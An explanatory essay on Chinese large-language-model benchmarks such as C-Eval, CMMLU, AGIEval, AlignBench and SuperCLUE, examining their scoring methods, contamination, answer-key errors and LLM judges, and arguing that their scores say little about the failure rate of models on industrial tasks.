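# Benchmarks for Chinese Large Language Models and Their Limited Relevance to Industrial Applications

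## What is a Chinese benchmark, and what does industrial reliability mean?

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and developers use to compare models. Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and reply to written questions in ordinary prose. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Chinese benchmarks pose their tasks in Chinese. The best known of them, C-Eval, CMMLU and AGIEval, are exam suites, meaning that they take their questions largely from school, university and professional exams.

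Companies are meanwhile trying out language models on industrial work. *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions equipment monitoring, fault diagnosis, maintenance planning and production scheduling. A plant manager choosing a model for such a job can easily find exam scores, but will have a much harder time finding out how often the model would give a wrong answer on the shop floor. Whether exam scores help to estimate this is disputed.

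### How a question reaches a model

Each C-Eval question has four options, only one of which is correct. For example, a high-school chemistry question asks in what volume ratio a strong acid at pH 2 and a strong alkali at pH 13 must be mixed to reach pH 11, and offers 11:1, 9:1, 1:11 and 1:9. The correct answer is 9:1. The tester sends the question and its options to the model, and a short script extracts the chosen letter from the reply.

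A C-Eval score is hard to compare with others unless the test setting is known, because the setting can change the score considerably. In a zero-shot test the model sees only the question, while in a five-shot test it first sees five solved questions from the same subject. In an answer-only test the model gives the letter immediately, while in a chain-of-thought test it writes out its reasoning first. Huang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *C-EVAL*, report that GLM-130B, a Chinese model of the time, scored 44.0% zero-shot, 40.3% five-shot and only 28.8% five-shot with chain-of-thought. For GPT-4, then the strongest model, chain-of-thought raised the college physics score from 50.6% to 60.2%.

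The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Blind guessing among four options gives 25%, so the scale really starts there. A rough correction is easy to work out. Suppose a model can answer a share *k* of the questions outright and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

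GPT-4's zero-shot average of 66.4% on C-Eval corresponds to *k* of about 55%. The weakest model in the same comparison scored 29.6%, which sounds like almost a third of the exam and corresponds to about 6%. (Real models often rule out one or two options and guess among the others, so *k* is only a guide.)

Free-text answers can't be graded by matching a letter, as multiple-choice answers can, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, usually against a reference answer. *IndustryBench* (2026), a set of 2,049 questions on industrial purchasing, uses Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to grade answers from 0 to 3. In a sample of 198 answers, the judge's grade exactly matched a human expert's in 84.3% of cases. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* that this method can be circular, since a judge may favour answers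 that resemble its own.

Most of these tests are also closed-book, meaning the model is given only the question and cannot look anything up. This isolates what the model learned in training. A plant could connect the model to its own manuals and standards, which may fix some errors but introduce others, for example when the search returns the wrong document.

### From language tasks to exam suites

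*CLUE*, published by Xu, Hu and colleagues in 2020, was the first large-scale benchmark for understanding Chinese. It combines nine language tasks. For example, the model sorts news headlines into 15 categories and app descriptions into 119, picks the idiom that fits a gap in a passage, and, in several tasks, answers questions about a text. Researchers trained each model separately for each task on labelled examples, including more than 53,000 for the headlines. The best model averaged 74.9 points, against 85.1 for humans. Because the tasks mostly supplied the text the model needed, they tested its command of Chinese far more than its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or law.

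People use chat models to answer questions on any subject from a prompt, with no separate training for each task, so this design no longer suits them. Older benchmarks could also become saturated, meaning that leading models scored so high that the benchmark no longer separated them. Ni and colleagues recount that this had already happened in English, where the model BERT soon passed human performance on GLUE, the collection on which CLUE was modeled, and harder tests had to follow. Three Chinese exam suites, AGIEval, C-Eval and CMMLU, appeared between April and June 2023. Huang and colleagues still described CLUE as the best available Chinese standard when they wrote, but thought it was well behind the models.

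*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses official exams because millions of people sit them every year and they set a recognised standard of human ability. It leaves out questions that only a human expert could grade and keeps those with a fixed answer. Fixed answers make exam suites easy to score, but they also exclude essays, reports and repair plans.

Exam questions also circulate on the internet, where developers collect training text. When test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, which is called contamination, a benchmark can end up measuring memory instead of ability. Huang and colleagues tried to limit contamination by taking most of their questions from mock exams and small local exams, often in PDF or Word files, and by keeping the test answers private. That protection ended on 26 July 2025, when the team announced on C-Eval's *Leaderboard* page that it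 would stop maintaining the ranking and publicly release the test set.

### What a plant needs from an answer

"Industrial" covers manufacturing, energy, mining, construction and the process industries, such as steel and chemicals. It excludes general commerce but includes buying parts and materials for a plant. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used a similar definition in *An Empirical Study on Large Language Models in Accuracy and Robustness*, for which they wrote the first set of Chinese industrial questions. They cover eight sectors, which are electronics, equipment manufacturing, iron and steel, mining, power, petrochemicals, building materials and textiles. Wang and colleagues cover seven, including aerospace and rail transit. Both benchmarks are sector-specific, meaning they are built from the documents, questions or tasks of one or more industries.

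In a hypothetical case, an operator in a workshop that grinds aluminium parts asks a model which hose to use on an industrial vacuum cleaner, because the fine dust in the room can explode. Dust rushing through an ordinary plastic hose builds up static charge, and a spark can ignite the dust cloud. The operator therefore needs a properly earthed anti-static hose.

The answer has to be correct in its details. "Use a suitable hose" is true but doesn't help an operator who needs the limit on the hose's electrical resistance and the document that sets it. In China, that document may be a GB/T standard, a recommended national standard that sets terms, thresholds and procedures for products and processes. An answer can sound competent and still be wrong in many ways. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a paper on training models for industrial purchasing, lists the typical errors: citing a superseded edition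 of a standard, converting units wrongly, recommending flanges with incompatible ratings, assuming loads without grounds, and treating a product as having a property that its catalogue does not mention.

The answer should also stay the same when someone repeats the question or rewords it, as a colleague on the night shift might when asking about the same hose. Models can fail here for two reasons. The first is chance. A model normally draws each next word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Li and colleagues set temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero where they could, and found that the GPT models' answers still varied. The second reason is sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues measure this as robustness, the share of altered questions on which a model keeps the answer it gave to the original. They altered questions by writing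 "1m" for "100cm", replacing terms with trade synonyms, reordering the options or naming the industry before the question. Robustness should be reported with accuracy, because a model that recommended the same wrong hose every time would have a perfect robustness score.

Sometimes a model should reply that it does not know. If the operator asks about a hose by a small manufacturer's product code, the model may have no information about it. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4, when asked about an insulating oil called DB-45, replied that it lacked the necessary information. They could not tell whether this was true, but they preferred the reply to a faulty answer. On a four-option exam question, a model that guesses scores a quarter of a point on average, while one that declines to answer scores nothing, so a developer who cares about the exam score has good reason to make the model guess.

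Finally, the answer must not endanger anyone, which is a separate requirement from being correct. A model might name the anti-static hose and give the right resistance, but then advise the operator to loosen the dust with compressed air first. This would throw the dust into the air, where it can fuel an explosion. An answer that contradicts a safety-critical requirement in the source document is a safety violation, and *IndustryBench* gives it zero points however good the rest of it is.

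Industrial reliability means giving correct, consistent and safe answers on real industrial tasks, at a known and acceptably low failure rate. The acceptable rate depends on the task. If a plant's staff ask a model 200 questions a day and it fails on 1% of them, they receive about two bad answers a day. That may be tolerable for questions about the wording of a maintenance log, but not for questions about explosive dust. Someone also has to know that the rate is 1% on the kinds of questions the staff ask. The plant can reduce the number of bad answers that reach the operator by putting checks around the model. For high-consequence specifications such as pressure-vessel ratings, *IndustryLLM* calls for lookups in external standards, fixed rule checks, and a procedure by which the model abstains and a human expert takes over.

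### Two claims about the existing tests

Li and colleagues built their question set because they considered existing benchmarks for Chinese models unsuited to industry. They say these benchmarks test dialogue, common sense and creative writing, "focus on conversational settings", and assess skills with no industrial relevance, such as writing poetry. They argue that industry relies on formal and professional documents, and that its decision-makers are unlikely to accept a test built on open-ended conversation.

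They cite C-Eval for common-sense reasoning, and their references for creative writing include CMMLU and AGIEval, so their criticism covers exam suites as well as tests of chat. It combines two claims, and one could be false and the other true. The first is that the content of existing tests is conversational. The second is that scores on those tests don't predict much about industrial use. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues made a narrower criticism that does not depend on whether the tests are conversational. They say that engineering questions make up less than 5% of C-Eval and of MMLU, the English exam suite that inspired it, and that most of these questions ask for recall of facts or simple understanding. They conclude that we can learn little from such a test about how well a model can reason with industrial knowledge.

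Huang and colleagues hold the opposite view, though they too wanted to move beyond chat. They argue that models of different strength can look alike in casual conversation and that hard tasks bring out the difference, so they turned to exams. They call multiple-choice questions "a simple but good proxy" for a model's potential in advanced abilities, mainly world knowledge and reasoning. Once a model has these abilities, they argue, developers can bring them out in many downstream applications through specialised training. Zhong and colleagues make a stronger claim about official exams, which they believe reflect the practical challenges that people meet in various fields.

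*C-EVAL* makes a claim about a model's potential and assumes further training before deployment. It also acknowledges that its suite leaves out safety, bias, robustness and the use of outside tools.

If exam questions are a good proxy for industrial reliability, the models that lead on C-Eval should also lead on questions from steelworks and power stations, at least after comparable training. If the exam suites lack industrial relevance, the two rankings should be largely unrelated. Matching rankings would be enough for a manager who only wants to pick the better of two models, but deciding whether an operator in the grinding workshop may rely on a model's answer also requires its failure rate, which a ranking does not include.

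## What do C-Eval, CMMLU and AGIEval measure?

Each of the three suites tests a model on exam questions and reports its score as a percentage. The suites use different exams and scoring rules, and only a small part of each concerns the work done in industrial plants.

| Suite | Questions | Divisions | Main sources | Form of answer | GPT-4 in 2023, with solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 13,948 | 52 subjects | mock exams | one of four options | 68.7% |
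| CMMLU | about 11,500 | 67 subjects | mock exams, quiz shows, scanned documents | one of four options | 71.0% |
| AGIEval | 8,062 | 20 tasks | official past exams | an option or a short exact answer | 59.2% |

### C-Eval

C-Eval has 1,409 middle-school questions, 1,594 from high school, 6,249 from college and 4,696 from professional exams. Huang and colleagues chose at least one college subject from each of the education ministry's 13 categories of undergraduate degree. The 12 professional subjects come from the official directory of vocational qualifications and include exams for physicians, accountants, tour guides and several kinds of engineer.

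Most of C-Eval's questions come from mock exams that anyone could download. Some of the college questions come from past papers at leading universities, which students had shared, and about 2,000 are practice questions for graduate-school applicants, used with permission from the website Weipu. To give every question exactly four options, the team discarded questions with fewer and randomly deleted wrong options from those with more.

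A question from the clinical medicine subject asks which silica dust particles are most likely to cause silicosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The options are particles larger than 5 micrometres, 4 to 5, 1 to 2, and 2 to 3, and the answer is 1 to 2. Miners and stonecutters get silicosis, so this is one of the general exam questions that relate to industry, but it tests a fact from a medical textbook. Someone who runs the ventilation in a mine needs to know the permitted concentration of dust, how to sample the air, and what to do when a sample exceeds the limit.

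A model's C-Eval score is the unweighted average of its accuracy in the 52 subjects, so middle-school geography, with 125 questions, counts as much as college economics, with 557. The correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the answer letters, and a model that always chose C would get 26.4%. Huang and colleagues shuffled the options into five random orders and found that ChatGPT's average hardly changed.

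C-Eval Hard is a subset of C-Eval covering eight difficult subjects: advanced mathematics, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics, high-school mathematics, and both college and high-school physics and chemistry. GPT-4 scored 53.3% on these without solved examples. Eight of the eleven models compared scored between 24.4% and 32.1%, which is close to guessing.

### CMMLU

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the second large suite, *CMMLU*. (They are not the Li and colleagues who wrote the industrial questions.) They hired four annotators with at least an undergraduate education and paid them 50 yuan an hour to collect questions by hand. The work took about 250 hours, or roughly 78 seconds per question if that figure covers everyone's time. The annotators looked for mock exams, quiz-show questions and non-public material, and took more than 80% of the questions from PDF files using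 text-recognition software. The paper's text gives the total as 11,528 questions, but its tables add up to 11,582, probably because two digits were swapped.

CMMLU's 67 subjects range from primary school material to professional exams. More than ten of them rarely appear in standard exams but matter in daily life, such as Chinese food culture and driving rules. One sample question asks why an oil tanker truck drags an iron chain along the ground. The options are to mark it as an oil tanker, to give off heat, to warn other road users with its noise, and to prevent harm from static by conducting charge into the ground.

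The last option is correct, and it describes the same hazard as the dusty hose in the grinding workshop. A model that picks it has connected static electricity with earthing, but the option already states the explanation, and most adults could rule out the other three. When an operator asks which hose to buy, the question comes without a list of possible answers.

About a tenth of CMMLU's questions are harder than this, because they list several statements and ask which combination is true. Without solved examples, GPT-4 scored 51.1% on these questions and 69.7% on the rest. These are perhaps the closest exam questions come to checking a procedure, since misjudging one statement makes the whole answer wrong.

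Li, Zhang and colleagues scored open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to A, B, C and D as its next word and taking the highest as its answer. For closed models such as GPT-4, they extracted the letter from the written reply. When they told models to reason step by step first, most scored no better and several scored much worse, partly because the script that extracted the answers could not find a letter in some replies. For Xverse, the share of such replies rose by almost 20 percentage points.

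The evaluation toolkit EvalScope now runs CMMLU by asking the model to think step by step and put the letter of its answer on the last line. A recent CMMLU score and one from 2023 may therefore come from quite different procedures, even though the questions are the same.

### AGIEval

Many of the official exams in AGIEval are not Chinese. Of its 8,062 questions, 2,080 come from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, and 2,000 from the Chinese lawyer qualification test. Another 651 are logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam, which appear again in English translation. The rest come from American exams: 1,000 questions from the LSAT for law schools, 426 from the SAT for colleges, 254 mathematics questions from the GRE and GMAT for graduate and business schools, and 1,000 from school mathematics competitions. In total, 41% of the suite is in English, so the overall score is a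 poor measure of ability in Chinese unless the tester reports the Chinese tasks separately.

In a Gaokao biology question, the candidate has to find the false statement about the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. The four statements are that it senses the concentration of body fluids, regulates water and salt balance, senses body temperature, and secretes both antidiuretic hormone and thyroid-stimulating hormone. The last is false because the pituitary gland produces thyroid-stimulating hormone.

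Some of AGIEval's questions are fill-in-the-blank rather than multiple-choice, and an answer to these counts only if it matches exactly. GPT-4 answered 47.0% of the Gaokao's multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly and 16.1% of the fill-in ones. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the options help, but guessing alone accounts for a good part of it.

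AGIEval also includes human results for comparison. Zhong and colleagues scaled candidates' marks to estimate that the average Gaokao candidate gets about 69% in English, 66% in chemistry and 71% in physics. GPT-4 got 91.9% in English, 51.7% in chemistry and 39.0% in physics. Physics and chemistry are the AGIEval tasks closest to the work of an industrial plant, and in 2023 the strongest model scored well below the average candidate in both.

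The accuracy score does not show why a model failed. To find out, the team asked doctoral students and researchers to examine 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers per task. The model had usually understood the question. It more often failed to recall specialised knowledge, for example in law, biology and physics, or made mistakes in multi-step reasoning. The annotators also found that ChatGPT sometimes replaced one concept with a similar one partway through its reasoning, and could draw different conclusions from the same condition when the surrounding text changed.

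### The case for exam questions

Huang and colleagues gave the fullest defence of exams in the first version of *C-EVAL*, from May 2023. They argued that developers need quick, automatic feedback on a model while they are building it, and that exams separate strong models from weak ones better than casual chat does. Examiners have also already designed exams to test several aspects of people's ability, and the multiple-choice format gives an unambiguous score.

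Huang and colleagues still had to explain why an exam score should matter to someone who wants to build an application. A foundation model has only learned to continue text, not to follow instructions, so it may know a great deal and still do badly on a question given without examples. They therefore preferred the five-shot setting, in which five solved questions show the model what kind of answer is expected. They argued that the model's underlying abilities are what count, because a developer can teach it to follow instructions later with a little extra training, called instruction tuning. A five-shot exam score would then show what the model could do in an application "after simple further adaptation".

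Their later results both support and weaken this argument. It is easier to defend if instruction tuning adds little knowledge or reasoning, as one pair of models in the final paper suggests. Without solved examples, Chinese-Alpaca-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Chinese-LLaMA-13B, scored 30.9%, against 29.6% for the original, so the tuning left it close to guessing.

Five of the eleven models, including GLM-130B, scored lower with solved examples than without them, which weakens the claim that such examples bring out a model's abilities. All five had been instruction-tuned. Huang and colleagues suspect that this tuning did not include solved examples, so the examples interfered with the models' answers. If so, a five-shot score can understate what an instruction-tuned model can do.

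The paper's largest gap is the lack of an experiment on an application, such as adapting a model with a high C-Eval score and one with a low score to the same job and comparing the results. The evidence supports using C-Eval to screen out weak models, since a model that fails high-school chemistry is unlikely to be much use in a chemical plant. The evidence is weaker that a high-scoring model will do well there, which needs to be tested with industrial questions.

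Huang and colleagues also write that developers are now building systems that use tools, receive feedback and act. A maintenance assistant that looks up a standard, orders a part or changes a setting is such a system. It depends on tool use, safety and robustness, which their suite does not test.

### How much of this is industrial?

The appendix to *C-EVAL* lists the number of questions in each subject, so readers can check Wang and colleagues' figure of under 5% for engineering. Four of the professional exams are for engineers, covering electrical engineering, metrology (maintaining and calibrating measuring instruments), fire engineering and environmental impact assessment. The share depends on how many of these exams count as engineering and whether related subjects do too.

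| Subjects counted as industrial | Questions | Share of C-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and metrology engineer | 629 | 4.5% |
| ... and fire engineer | 947 | 6.8% |
| ... and environmental impact assessment engineer | 1,264 | 9.1% |
| ... and urban and rural planner | 1,733 | 12.4% |
| ... and college physics and chemistry | 2,186 | 15.7% |

So the claim holds for C-Eval only on the narrowest count. It is also hard to reconcile with a table in the same paper, where Wang and colleagues count three engineering subjects in C-Eval without naming them. Any three of the four engineer exams make up at least 6.3% of C-Eval's questions. The table may instead include computing courses, which have fewer questions, but those are hardly industrial.

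Their broader point still holds after the correction. C-Eval has more questions for accountants and tax accountants (994) than for electrical, metrology and fire engineers together (947). A larger share of engineering questions would not fix the choice of subjects, because none of the 139 subjects and tasks in the three suites is mechanical engineering, chemical engineering, metallurgy or mining.

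A rough check is also possible on their description of the engineering questions as mostly recall or simple understanding, because reasoning step by step should help with a calculation and do little for a remembered fact. *C-EVAL* gives scores with and without step-by-step reasoning for four models in every subject. In electrical engineering all four did better with it, and GPT-4 went from 49.9% to 56.0%. In environmental impact assessment none of them improved, and GPT-4 fell from 63.7% to 59.8%. For fire engineers three of the four did slightly or clearly worse. So the description seems right for fire safety and environmental assessment and wrong for electrical engineering, where many questions probably need working out. (Reasoning can also lower a score for other reasons, such as an answer that the script fails to read.)

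The engineer exams were also among the hardest for GPT-4. Without solved examples, it averaged 55.3% on the four exams, against 66.4% on all 52 subjects. It scored 45.0% on the fire engineer exam and 48.7% on the electrical engineer exam, its third and fifth lowest subject scores. Both are below its average on C-Eval Hard, although Huang and colleagues put neither exam in that subset.

CMMLU's three engineering-related subjects are electrical engineering (172 questions), engineering hydrology (106) and construction project management (139), which together make up 3.6% of the suite. The hydrology questions cover topics such as precipitation and air pressure, so they would be more useful for planning dams than for manufacturing. A more generous count that includes food science, which covers processing and preservation, would bring the share to 4.8%. CMMLU also covers computer science, computer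 security and machine learning, which a university might call engineering but which are not part of industry in the sense used here.

AGIEval has no engineering at all. The nearest it gets is 407 Gaokao questions in physics and chemistry, 5.0% of the total.

### What the average hides

A subject's share of the questions matters less than its weight in the score. Since C-Eval averages over subjects, each of the 52 contributes about 1.9% of the result whatever its size. Suppose a model scores 95% in 50 subjects and only 40% in electrical and metrology engineering. Its average is

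$$\frac{50 \times 95 + 2 \times 40}{52} = 92.9.$$

A model that scores 40% on electrical and metrology questions can have the same average as one that scores 92.9% in every subject, but a manager at a power company would much prefer the second. Corrected for guessing, a score of 40% means that the first model can answer about a fifth of those questions.

Looking at scores by subject would help, but C-Eval's leaderboard makes this difficult because its columns cover only the average, the Hard subset and four broad groups (science and technology, social science, humanities, and "others"). Electrical and metrology engineering belong to the first group. The exams for fire engineers and environmental assessors belong to "others", alongside sports science, medicine and tax accounting. If the model in the example scored 95% on the other 18 subjects in the science group, its science column would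 show 89.5%. A reader might suspect a problem from that score but couldn't tell which subjects caused it.

Subject scores are also less precise than the average. C-Eval's test set has roughly 340 questions for electrical engineers, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five points either way from sampling alone. For engineering hydrology in CMMLU, with about 100 questions, the margin is nearly ten points. Huang and colleagues warn against reading subject scores from C-Eval's validation set, whose answers they published from the start, because it has fewer than 30 questions per subject.

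### Scores then and now

In 2023 GPT-4 was the only model to average more than 60% on C-Eval. It scored 68.7% in the five-shot setting, over 14 points more than the next model, ChatGPT. As of November 2026, the tracking site LLM Reference lists 19 models, with scores from 42.8% to 92.8%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, has the highest score, which was reported by its developer. With the correction for guessing, GPT-4 could answer about 58% of the questions without guessing, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero about 90%.

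DeepSeek published that model in January 2025, and it still ranks first almost two years later. Newer models are surely no worse at Chinese exams, so probably either their developers seldom report C-Eval scores any more or the site has missed them. The ranking therefore no longer helps anyone choose between current models.

C-Eval is close to saturation at scores near 93%. Its full test set has 12,342 questions, so the margin of error at that level is only about half a point, and a two-point difference between models would be statistically significant. But when models miss so few questions, wrong answer keys and memorised questions can account for as much of that difference as ability does.

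### Wrong answer keys

Li, Zhang and colleagues checked a random 5% of the questions in each CMMLU subject against online sources. They estimate that about 2% of the suite is faulty, either because the key is wrong or because the correct answer is not among the options. They thought this did not matter, since most models were struggling to reach 60%. That was reasonable in 2023, but for a model that scores 92%, these faults could account for up to a quarter of its errors.

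The estimate rests on roughly a dozen faulty questions in a 5% sample of about 580. The check would have covered about nine questions in electrical engineering and about five in engineering hydrology, far too few to tell whether the answer keys in these subjects are reliable. *C-EVAL* describes several rounds of checking by the team but gives no error rate.

The English suite MMLU has had a more thorough audit. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports a manual review of 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. The reviewers found answer keys that recorded C where the source had B, and questions that lacked the context needed to answer them. MMLU's data collection was poorly documented, so they could seldom trace how an error got in. Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of C-Eval or CMMLU, so it is hard to know whether a model that scores 93% is still making mistakes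 or is being marked wrong because of errors in the key.

### Has the model seen the questions?

C-Eval has the strictest precautions against contamination, with questions from obscure sources and private test answers. CMMLU's makers also looked for obscure sources, but they published everything, including the answers, and accept that an open benchmark cannot keep its questions out of training data. The two benchmarks share 74 identical questions, so training a model on CMMLU would also expose it to a few of C-Eval's answers.

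AGIEval uses official exams, which circulate widely and so may appear in a model's training data. Zhong and colleagues tested how much this affected scores. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the model could not have seen the 2022 Gaokao papers. In geography it scored 73.0% on the 2022 questions and 76.9% on the full set, and in biology it did slightly better on the 2022 questions. In chemistry its score fell from 51.7% on the full set to 42.2%, but this could be chance because there were 64 questions from 2022.

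The drop in multiple-choice mathematics is harder to dismiss. GPT-4 scored 47.0% on the full set, but about 50% on the old questions and 29.8% on the 47 new ones, a larger gap than chance would normally produce. Either memorisation of the old questions or an unusually difficult 2022 paper could explain it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that AGIEval remains useful, which seems fair for the other subjects, but the mathematics score is still in doubt.

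*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for contamination that doesn't require dates. A question's four options can be arranged in 24 orders, and a model that has never seen the question should assign no order a much higher probability than the others. The test measures the probability that the model assigns to the question text with the options in each order, and counts the question as leaked if the original order is the most probable.

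The researchers tested the method on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B after training the model further on 500 CMMLU questions. After one pass through the questions, the method flagged only 26% of them. After five passes, it flagged 98%. It flagged about 5% of the questions held back from training, close to the 4% expected by chance. So the method will miss most questions that appeared only once in a model's training data, and a high leakage figure suggests repeated exposure.

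The method did worse in a parallel trial with Meta's LLaMA2 and MMLU, where it flagged about a fifth of the held-out questions. These questions may already have been in LLaMA2's training data. Some answer options may also have a natural order. For example, one Gaokao mathematics question in AGIEval offers 4, 8, 16 and 32, and any language model would assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

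Ni, Kong and colleagues then applied the method to 35 open models on four benchmarks, including C-Eval and CMMLU, and found the highest degree of leakage in the Qwen family. The method detects familiarity with the text of a question and its options, so this result does not prove that anyone trained on the answers. For C-Eval's test set, the questions and options were available while the answers were still private.

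The best evidence in Chinese on how familiarity with the questions affects scores comes from M3KE, an exam suite of 20,477 questions much like C-Eval. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested six small chat models on altered versions of the exam. They first removed the questions and left only the options. A model that had memorised which option was correct should still have done well, but Qwen-7B fell from 52.9% to 28.3% on the college questions, close to guessing. Shuffling the options lowered its score by about four points.

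GPT-4 then reworded the questions, with the options left unchanged. Qwen-7B's score dropped to 39.2%, and Baichuan2-7B's fell from 52.2% to 30.7%. The models had evidently not memorized a list of answers, but much of their success depended on the original phrasing. Some of the drop may have come from GPT-4 changing what the questions asked. These were also small models, and stronger ones may do better. Still, a drop of 14 or 21 points from rewording should concern a manager, because plant staff will not phrase their questions the way an exam does.

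The C-Eval team publicly released the benchmark's test set in July 2025, saying this would let developers check their models without uploading anything. The questions and answers can now also end up in future training data. Older scores need care too, because the validation set's answers had been public since 2023. Huang and colleagues recommended that set as a quick stand-in for the full test, since the two gave similar averages for the models of the time. A C-Eval score in a developer's report is hard to interpret unless the report states which set it comes from.

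## What do conversation and writing tests show about industrial use?

CMMLU and AGIEval, like C-Eval, contain no questions that ask a model to write a poem or keep up a conversation, yet Li and colleagues cite them as tests of creative writing. They put two more Chinese exam suites, MMCU and GAOKAO-Bench, in the same category, along with OpenCompass, a platform for running many benchmarks. This looks like a citation error, because they later describe AGIEval correctly as standardised exams and follow CMMLU in using multiple-choice questions for their own industrial set.

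The complaint about poetry is fair for Chinese tests that grade free-text conversation and writing. It was mistakenly applied to exam suites, which have other weaknesses.

### Grading prose with a language model

*AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) tests how well chat models meet the requests of Chinese users. Its 683 prompts come from an online chat service and from hard problems that researchers wrote. The largest of its eight categories are professional knowledge (124 prompts), role play (116) and mathematics (112). One prompt is the question of whether the clarinet and the soprano saxophone are in the same key. To keep the test difficult, the team gave the candidate prompts to three chat models and threw out the half on which the models did best.

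GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer. GPT-4 also drafted the references, which human annotators then corrected, using web sources for the two-thirds of prompts that depend on knowledge. The grading rules score the reference at 8, so a 9 or 10 means the reply is better than the reference. The criteria vary with the task and include creativity for writing and logical coherence for reasoning.

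The open-ended questions reward answers that cater to human preference, which the team describes as "long, detailed, and highly related content". The Chinese model ChatGLM-turbo scored 8.16 on these questions, ahead of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 7.42, but in mathematics it scored 4.74 against GPT-4's 7.56. An operator who needs a dilution ratio would want GPT-4, even if ChatGLM-turbo's advice is more pleasant to read. The overall score is of little help in this choice. Mathematics and logic make up half of it and six language categories share the other half, so professional knowledge, which covers history, music and law as well as physics, counts for a twelfth.

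To check GPT-4's grading, Liu, Lei and colleagues had people grade 3,200 answers from eight models. The models' average grades from GPT-4 and from people had a correlation of 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the answers to a single question, the correlation averaged only 0.64. GPT-4's errors largely cancel out over hundreds of answers, so it ranks models well. It is a much poorer guide to whether a particular answer is good, which is what matters to an operator acting on that answer.

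Agreement on single questions also varied by task. It was 0.74 for professional knowledge and 0.54 for both writing and open-ended questions. The lower figure would be expected if many writing and open-ended prompts have no single correct answer, because the judge and the annotators would then have less to base their judgments on.

Liu, Lei and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges can favour long answers and answers that resemble their own. Changing the judge can also change the score. *COIG-P* (2025), a project on Chinese training data, used GPT-4o to grade AlignBench because of limited computing resources. It reran the other models with the same judge, so its own comparisons are consistent, but differences between its scores and those from 2023 may reflect the change of judge as well as the models.

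### Winning a comparison

Other tests are scored by judging which of two answers is better. *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) has 600 open-ended questions in ten categories, including small talk, role play, calculation and safety. Half of them are follow-ups to the other half. A model's score is the share of its answers that GPT-4 rates at least as good as those ChatGPT gave in 2023.

An example from Xu, Li and colleagues shows how GPT-4 can misjudge answers. The question was a riddle about how to throw a ball as hard as you can and have it come back without touching anything or being returned by anyone. The usual answer is to throw it straight up. One model's answer at least mentioned gravity, while the other's gave tips on spin, choosing a suitable ball and practising. GPT-4 preferred the tips, calling them "more comprehensive and beneficial". This is only one example, and over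 a sample of questions the win rates from GPT-4 and from human raters had a correlation of 0.80. Still, a list of sensible-looking steps that misses the point is a common kind of bad answer to maintenance questions.

The team also turned the 300 opening questions into multiple-choice ones. Seven of the eight Chinese models scored between 55.7% and 60.7% on these, but they won or tied between 28.9% and 65.3% of the open-ended comparisons. Across all eight models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.55, which is not statistically significant for so few models. Xu, Li and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores do not capture what users prefer. A model's success in open-ended comparisons is therefore also an uncertain guide to what it knows.

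SuperCLUE also collected 9,900 votes from the public. On its LangYa Leaderboard, visitors typed a question, read replies from two anonymous models and chose the one that better matched their expectations. The small model RWKV-world-7B won or tied 80.2% of its votes. Its multiple-choice score was 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and it won or tied only 12.5% of its comparisons with ChatGPT. MOSS and Ziya-13B did better than RWKV on both of those tests but worse with the voters. Every voting figure looks high because a tie counts as a success for both models, and RWKV's opponents on the platform were weaker than ChatGPT. Voters presumably asked easy questions or could not tell when an answer was wrong, and in either case their votes give little assurance that a model would work well in a plant.

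Xu, Li and colleagues report that scores on their follow-up questions predict the votes well, with a correlation of 0.90. Their table yields that figure only for the five Chinese models with votes. Including Claude-instant and RWKV-world lowers it to about 0.69 and the correlation between multiple-choice scores and votes from 0.80 to about 0.40.

### What a rating can and cannot contain

Voting platforms usually turn votes into Elo ratings, a system first devised for chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for A is

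$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After the vote, A's rating becomes

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one vote can move the rating. Suppose A has 1,000 points, B has 1,100 and $K$ is 32. A's expected result is 0.36. If A wins, it gains about 20 points and B loses as many.

A vote enters the calculation only as $S_A$, which has three possible values. A loss therefore lowers a model's rating by the same amount whether its answer was clumsy or could cause a dust explosion, assuming the voter notices the danger. Expected results also depend only on the difference between two ratings, so the ratings could all stay the same even if every model on a platform became half as likely to give dangerous advice. Nobody can therefore calculate a failure rate from an Elo rating, however many votes it is based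 on.

Writing tests now use the same method. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes Arena-Write, which compares a model's answers to 100 writing instructions with those of six baseline models and summarises the wins as an Elo rating. The rating therefore measures how well a model writes relative to those six models.

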